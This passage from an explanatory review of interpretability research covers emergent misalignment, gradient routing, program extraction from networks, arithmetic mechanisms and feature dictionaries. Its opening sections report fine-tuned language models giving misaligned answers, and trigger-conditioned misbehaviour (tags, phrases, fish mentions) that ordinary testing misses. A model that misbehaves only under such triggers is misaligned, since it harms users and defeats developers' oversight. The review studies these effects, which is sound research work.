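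Nadaf also measured the overlap from the two-input example, using the first training step and the gradient of the model's preference for misaligned answers. The first step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more than the first step on the same code in an educational setting. Ordinary chat data pushed it further still, so most of this overlap is unrelated to bad intentions. After full training, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the insecure-code models were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% from the educational ones, so Betley and colleagues' contrast did not reappear in this smaller model.

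Other studies have found recurring internal changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in every model it examined, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found moderate to high overlap between the activation changes on training prompts and those on unrelated test prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution to misalignment, and the same heads held three of the top five positions in every fine-tuned model. These heads might matter after any kind of fine-tuning, so the ranking is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' steering.

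### How general is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how often emergent misalignment occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

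The result also depends on how researchers measure it. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate varies with the model that grades the answers, the threshold and the questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code almost completely undid the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examined a similarly rapid recovery and found that most of it depended on the length of the training responses.

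Harmless data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) reports that models trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and models trained on scatological preferences did so 4.5% of the time. These results weaken the claim that the model infers a malicious character from malicious examples, but not the case for shared representations, because training on aesthetic preferences still changed a different behaviour by leading to harmful advice.

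### A condition that nobody wrote

The spread of misaligned behaviour can also depend on a cue in the prompt. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on harmful medical advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the response between start and end tags. When unrelated questions included this instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were misaligned. Without it, the rate was 0% to 1%, even though the training data contained no good answers to contrast with the bad ones.

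This behaves much like an `if` statement, but the condition is graded. In one model, the original instruction produced 21.8% misaligned answers, and two rewordings produced 11.2% and 10.0%. Another version of the model learned to misbehave when told to begin its response with "it looks like a duck", and misbehaved even more often when told to begin with "it quacks like a duck". The separation between triggered and untriggered behaviour was also weaker for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned without any trigger.

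The two-input formula suggests how this could happen, though Saxena did not test the mechanism. Suppose the first number of an input represents content that all questions share, and the second represents the trigger. If the training input is (0.3, 1), its overlap with an unrelated question is 0.09 without the trigger (0.3, 0) and 1.09 with it (0.3, 1). A reworded trigger that sets the second number to 0.5 gives an overlap of 0.59. The same shared weights can therefore produce very different behaviour with and without the trigger, so the trigger's effect doesn't show that the bad behaviour has a separate mechanism.

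Triggers can also arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, of which 10% to 30% were harmful fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The mixture suppressed misalignment on ordinary questions, but the misalignment returned when a question mentioned something related to fish, such as a fishing trip. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that the rest of the model's behaviour had not changed.

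### Choosing which weights learn

Developers can also try to prevent the overlap during training. This avoids having to find separable parts in the finished weights, as researchers do when they decompose the weights and edit the pieces by hand. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that lets chosen examples change only chosen parts of a network. It needs one extra line of code per layer:

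```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The function `detach()` keeps an activation's value but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to the original activation, so the output doesn't change, but the gradient passes back only where the mask is 1.

In a simple experiment, researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A second decoder, trained only on the half for 5 to 9, could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same blur for all the others. Without routing, a network trained on only half of the digits learned a code that also worked for the rest, so the separation went against what the network would otherwise have learned.

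Routing a few examples can also affect related ones. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model, that dimension came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" too. They call this absorption. Once a region contains useful features, the network uses them for related text and is less likely to learn them again elsewhere.

Removing the region afterwards affected more than the targeted behaviour. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words about virology to part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters and then deleted that part. Prediction error rose by 1.69 on biology texts of the kind they wanted the model to forget, and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and two of the biology texts, the increases shrank to 0.18 on biology texts and 0.03 on web text. The deletion had therefore removed something specific to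 biology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on the deleted part.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this dependence by training part of the time without the region. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

| Training text | What runs | Which weights learn |
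|---|---|---|
| Biology | The whole network | Only the biology weights |
| Some of the other articles | The network with the biology weights at zero | Only the other weights |
| The remaining articles | The whole network | All weights |

After training, the researchers set the biology weights to zero. The resulting model was worse at biology than models with the same general performance that were trained without the biology articles. Those models could still learn biology from articles with other labels, but routing seems to have moved some of that knowledge into the biology weights, so zeroing them removed it too. In a smaller test with English and Spanish stories, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

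The removal was also hard to reverse. The Wikipedia model needed 350 steps of retraining to relearn biology, compared with 50 for a model trained on all the data and then put through a standard unlearning procedure. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was mostly in the deleted weights, at least in a small model. The researchers measured only prediction error, because models this small are too weak for tests of dangerous skills.

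Shilov and colleagues reported that their method needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Others have found larger drawbacks. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used gradient masking to confine repeated texts to certain neurons, and the model performed worse than an ordinary one even before anything was removed. Removal then did more damage the longer the model had trained.

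Some of the damage to other abilities may be unavoidable. After the biology weights were removed, the Wikipedia model was also worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained on everything except the biology articles. A programmer who deletes a function has the same problem if other parts of the program still call it.

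## Recovering a program from a trained network

Removing or editing parts of a network shows which tasks depend on them, but not how they compute an answer. If a network runs something like a program, researchers should be able to write the program down and check it against the network's activations. They have done this for small networks trained on one task each. For language models, they have proposed several competing accounts of how the models do even two-digit addition.

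### Checking a program against a network

Two programs can give the same answers through different steps. To add three numbers, one program might compute s = a + b and then s + c, while another computes t = b + c and then a + t. Causal abstraction is a way to test which of them, if either, describes what happens inside a network. A researcher proposes that certain activations hold a variable from one of the programs, such as s, then swaps those activations between two runs of the network.

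Suppose the network outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 16 for (4, 5, 7). The researcher copies the activations that might hold s from the second run into the first. In the program, s is now 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 12. If the activations hold t instead, t is now 5 + 7 = 12 and a is still 1, so the output should be 13. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs, and the score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. The patching experiments on translation used the same kind of swap to test for two variables, concept and language.

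A variable may not have neurons of its own, so researchers look for a map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, one of which holds the variable. They swap the value of that coordinate and convert the result back into activations. Saha and colleagues did this with their matrix Q when they looked for modules.

This freedom weakens the test. For example, a network's hidden layer might hold just the three inputs, (a, b, c), and its output neuron might add them in one step. A researcher can rewrite the layer as (a + b, a − b, c). Copying the first coordinate from the second run then gives (9, −1, 3), which converts back to a = 4, b = 5 and c = 3, so the network outputs 12. With the coordinates (a, b + c, b − c), the same procedure gives 13. The network passes the test for both programs, although it computes neither a + b nor b + c as a separate step.

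Those maps only add and subtract. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. If every input produces its own pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can relabel the patterns to suit any program, so the map performs the computation instead of the network. The paper reports perfect matches between an algorithm for completing a sentence with the right name and language models with random weights that could not do the task.

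Sun and Toneva therefore treat a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. They also cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and several circuits can fit one algorithm. Researchers can reduce the problem by allowing only simple maps, testing them on new inputs, and repeating the search on a network with random weights. Even a simple map can mislead, as the three-number example shows, so researchers also need to check whether the network computes the variable before it produces the output.

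Researchers can also compare networks without identifying the algorithm. The measure that distinguished sorting programs from counting programs in Sun and Toneva's constructed transformers can also compare ordinary language models. On the name task, where scores range from 0 to 1, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that traced one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Researchers might therefore be able to study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But a high score shows only that two models work alike, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why a few pairs from different families scored as high as they did.

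### From a recurrent network to Python

A researcher can also derive the program from the network instead of guessing it. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that automatically converts small recurrent networks into Python. These networks update their activations, or hidden state, with each input item, much as a loop updates a program's variables.

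MIPS first looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right. Even a small network can have untidy weights, because stretching or rotating the hidden state doesn't affect the output if the other weights compensate. MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a standard form, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. If these steps are skipped for a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the extracted program updates five variables with formulas such as `next_d = -b+e-x+472`. The tidied network yields a program that gives the same answers by storing the last five numbers and adding them.

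The next step makes the hidden states discrete. In Michaud and colleagues' view, the main difference between a trained network and an equivalent program is that the network is fuzzy and continuous. In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the digit to write and the carry. MIPS tabulated how each new pair of digits changes these bits and searched for short formulas that reproduce the table. This is the resulting loop, with clearer variable names:

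```
for i in range(10):
    c = s[i]; d = t[i]
    digit = carry ^ c ^ d
    carry = carry + c + d > 1
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. If both digits are 1 and there is no carry, the loop writes 0 and carries 1. This is the schoolbook method of addition in binary, starting from the rightmost digits, and nobody had given it to the network or to MIPS. The researchers also proved that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly. Because the proof is about the code, it applies to the network only as long as the hidden states stay in their clusters.

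MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write code from example inputs and outputs, solved 30, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so MIPS failed to recover a program from almost half of the networks with perfect accuracy.

Some of these failures were near misses, in which noise put a few wrong entries in the table. Others occurred because the network computed with continuous quantities, for example to track which digit was in the majority. Such a network may follow a simple rule, but its hidden states don't form a small set of clusters. The search also takes much more computation as the number of bits grows, because MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

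In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained modified transformers whose variables and attention patterns were discrete, so that the finished network could be converted directly into code. This makes the conversion easier, but it can't show whether an ordinary transformer would have learned a similar program.

### Rewriting a transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked on decompiling small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Decompiling means recovering readable code from the form that a machine runs. Their target language, D-RASP, is a version of RASP in which `aggregate` takes a weighted average over positions, as real attention does, so selection is graded.

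The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. Before the first layer, the activations at each position are a vector t for the token plus a vector p for the position. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying their activations, with a weight matrix in between. Leaving out the matrix, the product splits into four parts:

(t + p)(t′ + p′) = tt′ + tp′ + pt′ + pp′

Each part becomes a line of D-RASP with its own table of scores. The table for tt′, for instance, lists how strongly each token attends to each other token. It has 20 rows and 20 columns for an alphabet of 20 letters, regardless of how many neurons the network has. An MLP becomes a line that applies a function to all the variables computed so far. The last few lines convert the variables into a score for each possible next token.

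Layer normalization prevents this split, because it divides the activations at each position by their own spread, which depends on all the parts together. Huang and colleagues replace the division with a constant:

(x − x̄)/√(σ² + ε) · γ + β → (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

Here x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations at one position, γ and β are learned weights, and ε prevents division by zero. If the new constant γ′ leaves the network's outputs unchanged, the translation into D-RASP is exact.

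An exact translation can still be unreadable, because the program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines. With four heads per layer, and with each MLP split into functions of one variable, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so four layers increase it from 2 to 20,000. Each of the four heads in the fourth layer needs a line for every pair of the 2,000 variables present after the third layer, and these pairs account for 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

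Like the decision tree equivalent to a ReLU network, this program exists whether or not training has produced anything orderly. Researchers can find evidence of a learned algorithm only by seeing how much they can shorten the program.

### From sixteen million lines to three

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by attaching an adjustable gate to each connection. They train the gates to keep the program's predictions close to the network's while closing as many gates as possible. They replace each removed input with a constant, and they train the constants for layer normalization along with the gates. They prune large groups of connections first and expand only what is left, so they never write out all sixteen million lines.

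They then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with entries from a library of simple operations. For example, the entry `k == q` attends to positions where two values are equal, and `k == q-1` attends to the position just before. Another operation keeps only the largest number in a list. If no entry fits, they simplify a table's scores to zeros and whole numbers where possible, while a person has to interpret a function from its inputs and outputs.

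The researchers judge each program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position. Decompilation succeeds if at least one program reaches 90%, and the researchers select the shortest one that does. This standard is strict for long outputs, because a program that agreed with the network 99% of the time at each position, independently, would match on only about 61% of outputs with 50 positions. A successful program may still differ from the network on up to 10% of inputs.

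Two transformers, one with a single layer and one with four, were trained to find the most frequent letter in a string. The programs recovered from them were 56 and 16,201,616 lines long, respectively, and both were reduced to equivalent three-line programs. The short program averages the tokens to get each letter's share of the string and uses the shares as scores for the answer.

### A program for nested brackets

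In another task, the network reads a string of opening brackets (a) and closing brackets (b), nested at most four deep, and must list at each step which symbols could come next. Huang and colleagues recovered this program:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it averages all the tokens so far equally. After a start marker and the brackets a a b, the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 1/2 for a and 1/4 for b. The second line compares these shares. An opening bracket (a) may follow if the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the share of the start marker. A closing bracket (b) may follow if a has the larger share, and the string may end if the shares of a and b are equal. Here the difference is 1/4, which is less than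 4 × 1/4, so either bracket may follow. After a a a a, the shares are 1/5, 4/5 and 0. The difference is then exactly 4 × 1/5, so only a closing bracket may follow. The last two lines turn the results into a yes or no for each symbol.

A programmer would keep a count of open brackets and write three `if` statements. In place of a count, the network can use the share of the start marker, which occurs once and so indicates how much one bracket contributes. Unlike counts, the shares become harder to tell apart as the string grows, since one bracket in a string of 150 changes them by less than 1%. That may be why the network's accuracy was perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols but 98.3% on longer ones. The second line is also still a learned function, not ordinary code. Huang and colleagues inferred its thresholds from its outputs for eleven sample inputs.

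In the program for sorting numbers, a graded signal replaces a separate branch that would check whether the list is finished. An attention step favours the smallest number that is larger than the current one. If there is such a number, attention concentrates on it, and the next operation selects it as the answer. If there is none, attention spreads over the whole list, which causes the same operation to produce the end marker.

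The program that copies a list that has no repeated items could be written entirely with library operations. It first labels every position with the token before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current token and copies the token from that position. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 14, the program finds the position labelled 14, which contains 23, and copies 23. Language models contain attention heads that work in the same way, called induction heads.

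### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to recover programs only from networks that still worked on the longer inputs, since a short program usually works on inputs of any length.

| Best network for each task | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic task, works on longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
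| Algorithmic task, fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, works on longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |

The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as nested brackets. The three failed algorithmic tasks were copying strings with many repetitions, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and adding binary numbers. The addition network got only half of the short sums right, so it had no correct method for the researchers to recover. Its failure doesn't show that transformers add without an algorithm.

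Better evidence comes from six other networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but failed on long ones. When the researchers looked for a program that only had to match the network on short inputs, three of the six failed the first stage. A network can therefore be almost always right on inputs of familiar length without containing a short program that this method can find.

The method also failed on five formal languages whose networks were 100% accurate at every length, because those networks stopped working when the researchers simplified layer normalization. One of them had learned brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. It would be odd if only the network for depth three lacked an algorithm. Huang and colleagues see the failures on networks that do not generalize as a finding about transformers rather than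 a fault in the method, but the bracket example shows that some failures are due to the method.

The result also depends on a network's random starting weights. The researchers trained ten networks per task, each from different starting weights. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter gave the same program. Across tasks, generalization and decompilation tend to go together, but neither guarantees the other. In a harder copying task, all ten networks worked on longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. In a task with three interleaved majority votes, two networks could be decompiled although none worked on longer inputs.

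All these transformers were small, and each learned one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are too varied, though it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

### How language models add

Addition allows a direct comparison because the program is familiar and MIPS recovered it from a small network. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A language model that answers in one step would have difficulty following this procedure. It often receives 36 as a single token, and it writes the answer from left to right, although the left digit depends on the carry from the right.

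Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found two parallel paths for addition. One path uses features for numbers of roughly the right size to estimate the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and its feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" favours answers that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

No step in this account computes a carry, and none is needed if the estimate is within 5 of the correct sum. An estimate of 88 would lead to 85, the closest number ending in 5, which is also the answer a pupil would get by forgetting to carry. A wrong answer of 85 would therefore not show which method a model had used. The model's own explanation is not good evidence either, since Claude described the carry method when the researchers asked how it had found the answer.

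Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about several open models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found that a small set of neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy on short arithmetic problems. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit. If one neuron supports every answer from 90 to 99 and another supports every answer ending in 5, only 95 gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules a "bag of heuristics" because they have no order and none can solve the problem alone.

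Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed something closer to a single algorithm in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). In three open models of medium size, they found that the activations for a number lie on a helix. One part of the helix grows steadily with the number, and other parts go round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A model can add two numbers on a circle by adding their angles, using identities such as

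cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36°, so the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Patching experiments supported the claim that the models use the helix. The evidence was weaker for how the MLPs combine the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum.

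These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 looks like an isolated rule if researchers study it alone. Ten such neurons, one for each last digit, would together represent the circle that repeats every 10. The steadily growing part of the helix could supply Claude's rough estimate. In all three accounts, several partial results make graded contributions to the answer, whereas the schoolbook method uses a chain of exact steps.

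The remaining disagreement is about whether a model looks up the result for each pair of last digits or computes it from their angles. A lookup table needs an entry for each of the 100 pairs, while adding angles also works for pairs that never occurred in training. The answers of ordinary language models cannot settle this, because these models have seen every pair many times. Researchers would have to train a model with some pairs left out, or trace neuron by neuron how a model gets from two numbers to their sum.

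None of this applies directly to a model that writes out its working, because it can follow the carry method by using its earlier text to store the carry.

### Is training a search for programs?

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that fits a set of examples. In MIPS, gradient descent does the searching, and the method only extracts the resulting program. Some researchers at AI companies and in mechanistic interpretability hypothesize more broadly that deep learning in general succeeds because training finds simple programs, made of small reusable steps, that explain the data.

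In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Modular addition is the best example of a program recovered from a trained network. A network can learn to add modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. As with division modulo 97, it memorizes those pairs long before it can solve the others. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that by the time the network could solve them all, it had placed the numbers on circles and was adding their angles, though its training examples contained only sums. A less exact example comes from an image network, in which a neuron for dog heads receives input from neurons for eyes, snouts and fur. That network uses the same edge detectors for many different objects.

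Another argument for the hypothesis is based on network size. To approximate every smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, a method needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, that is 100,000 parameters for 10 inputs and ten billion for 20. An image has far more inputs, so networks could not learn to recognize images unless the task had some special structure. According to the hypothesis, programs provide this structure, since a network of moderate size can represent anything a logic circuit of moderate size can compute.

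Another argument comes from a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of image network on real labels and on random ones. Both networks fitted their training labels, but only the one trained on real labels could classify new images. According to the hypothesis, real labels follow from a fairly short program, which training finds, whereas random labels can only be memorized.

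Critics can reply that the size argument and the random-label experiment show only that real data have structure that networks exploit, not that this structure is a program. The direct evidence for programs comes from a few unusually clear cases. Defenders answer with another 2017 experiment, in which Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running video games. Disabling single transistors did not reveal how the chip worked, even though it was running programs. This result is a good reason not to treat a failed search as proof that no program exists, but it isn't evidence that a trained network contains one.

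The hypothesis also depends on what counts as a program. If any combination of simple steps qualifies, so does a bag of heuristics, and the claim excludes very little. The narrower claim that networks generalize because they have learned short programs can be tested. Huang and colleagues found strong support for it in their algorithmic tasks. But their method found no short program in some networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs, so learning a task well doesn't require one.

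Networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same program. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms, depending on their architecture and training settings. Huang and colleagues recovered two different programs from networks that had learned the same copying task. One of the programs relied on a large table of three-token sequences.

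A more basic difficulty is that weights change smoothly, while programs change in discrete steps. If training gradually moves a soft gate from program A to program B, there is no point at which the network switches from one to the other. Until someone defines which sets of weights implement which program, the hypothesis can describe the network at the start and end of this change, but not in between.

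It also doesn't explain why gradient descent should prefer short programs. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight. No computer can carry out this procedure in full, and known approximations are extremely slow. Gradient descent, by contrast, only follows the local slope of the error. The neural race gives one reason gradient descent might favour shared machinery, but that result is for simplified networks with small starting weights. In the modular addition experiments, the preference for the general method comes largely from weight decay, which the researchers chose to add.

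## Inspecting a network by its features and weights

A whole language model is probably too varied to write as one short program, so researchers study it in pieces and have to decide what the pieces are. Olah argued in 2022 that reverse engineering requires understandable features, while modules may make it easier. A patient reader can work through a program written as one giant function, but a program whose memory isn't divided into variables is much harder to read. Olah adds that understandable features would themselves provide a kind of modularity, because each weight would connect two known features and a person could read it separately from the rest.

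A trained network has no declared variables, so researchers have tried three ways to get readable parts. They learn a dictionary of features from the activations, split the weights into simple pieces, or train a new network whose neurons and weights are easier to read.

### Learning a dictionary from activations

A sparse autoencoder, the tool Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona" feature, rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of directions from a long list, or dictionary. In its basic form, it computes

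f = ReLU(Eh + b)

h′ = Df + c

Each number in f is the strength of one dictionary entry, and the matching column of D, which has length 1, is that entry's direction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize

L = |h − h′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active entry in proportion to its strength, so a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. A layer with 1,000 activations might have a dictionary of 30,000 entries, with about 50 active for any one word. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compressed many rare features into a few dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse that compression.

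A transcoder has the same structure, but it receives the activations that enter an MLP and predicts the ones that leave it, so it can replace the MLP. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each entry contribute directly to the outputs of later MLPs. Anthropic used this type to trace the antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The entries have no names. A researcher or a language model reads the texts in which an entry is most active and writes a description that fits those texts.

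### Faults of the dictionaries

In a 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues called these dictionaries the most popular way to divide networks into parts without choosing the concepts in advance. They also listed many faults, several of which follow from the loss used to train the dictionaries.

Suppose an input is both French and a question, and the model represents the two features in directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate entries reconstruct this exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single entry for "French question", halfway between the two directions, also reconstructs it exactly, but its strength is √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. If the dictionary has spare entries, training therefore tends to replace a broad entry for questions with narrower ones for French questions, English questions and so on. This is called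 feature splitting. Some researchers don't consider it a problem, since narrow entries can also be informative, but a large enough dictionary could explain nothing by having one entry for every training example.

The same saving causes feature absorption. An entry for "begins with S" may be inactive on the word "snake" because the entry for "snake" already includes that information. If a variable `begins_with_s` behaved this way, a programmer who searched for every use of it would miss some, with no warning.

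Dictionaries also reconstruct activations imperfectly. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. A linear function of the original activations can predict much of the error, so it is not just noise. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they take more compute and split features further.

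The entries also depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally had no good entry for refusing a harmful request, while dictionaries trained on chat did. So a model may represent a concept even if the dictionary has no entry for it.

Tests from 2026 make it less certain that dictionary entries correspond to real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The researchers then trained dictionaries for real models with either the directions or the patterns of activity restricted to random values. These scored almost as well as ordinary dictionaries on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on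 probing for known properties (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that a dictionary can work well even if another training run would not find the same features.

These results show that the usual scores cannot distinguish a good dictionary from a partly random one, but not that every entry is meaningless. The antonym experiment, for example, checked a specific prediction about the effect of the same features in three languages, which is a harder test than an average score. Random dictionaries would be a useful control for such experiments too.

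A dictionary may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. This agrees with Li and Subramani's comparison of feature circuits and neuron circuits.

Transcoders can also misrepresent the order of a computation. Suppose a network computes t from its inputs and then computes its answer from t. A cross-layer transcoder can connect the inputs directly to the answer and leave out t. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model with a known circuit. The transcoder's circuit gives the right answers, but it can't be used to predict what happens when t changes.

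Someone studying a dictionary of features works from descriptions guessed from examples, where a reader of code would have names. These descriptions may not fit new text, and the dictionary's reconstruction error means that it is incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that activations are what a network's mechanisms act on, not the mechanisms themselves. A dictionary is therefore more like a log of a program's variables than a copy of its instructions.

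### Splitting the weights

The instructions of a network are mainly in its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each part is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors, like the matrix ROME adds when it edits a fact. The vector V determines what the part reads, and U determines what it writes. If V is (1, −1), U is (0, 2) and the incoming activations are (3, 1), the part reads 3 − 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (0, 2) = (0, 4). A matrix may have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

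There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the researchers set four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Faithful to the parameters | The parts add up to the original weights |
| Minimal | Any one input needs as few parts as possible |
| Faithful to the mechanism | The needed parts give the right output, whichever of the other parts stay on |
| Simple | Each part contains as little machinery as possible |

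The method meets the first requirement exactly by keeping a remainder that contains whatever the parts leave out, and training makes this remainder small. For the second, another network estimates how necessary each part is at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. For the fourth, a penalty discourages parts that are necessary for many inputs, because a single rank-one matrix can sometimes do two unrelated jobs.

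The third requirement rules out explanations that only look right. Consider a layer with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and this false decomposition:

| Part | Weight | Inputs that supposedly need it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −2 | None |

The parts add up to the layer's weight of 2. Part A alone turns 1 into 2, and part B alone turns 3 into 6, so each input needs only one part. But this decomposition is a lookup table, and it hides the fact that the layer doubles both inputs. We can test it by switching the supposedly unnecessary parts on and off. With A and B on and C off, the weight is 4 and the layer turns 1 into 4 instead of 2, so the decomposition fails.

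This requirement also prevents two parts that cancel each other out from counting as unnecessary. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it.

A real model has too many combinations of parts to test them all, and random sampling may miss the harmful ones. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use gradient ascent to search for the settings of the unnecessary parts that change the output most, and they train the decomposition to withstand them. In these settings, parts can also be partly on. If the explanations of two inputs pass this test, a researcher can combine their parts, and the combined set should still work for both inputs. Without this property, separate explanations could not be combined into an account of the whole network.

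### Ten thousand parts

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of English text and code. They split the 24 weight matrices other than those that convert words into activations and back. This produced 9,972 parts in use, with an average of 205 necessary at any one position.

They then measured how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

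| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| The necessary parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| The necessary parts alone | 2.94 | 12% |

The "unnecessary" parts contribute something, since the loss is higher when they are absent than when they run at random strengths. The 12% figure is close to the 10% for GPT-4's dictionary, but that dictionary replaced the activations of a single layer, while these parts replace almost all of a much smaller model.

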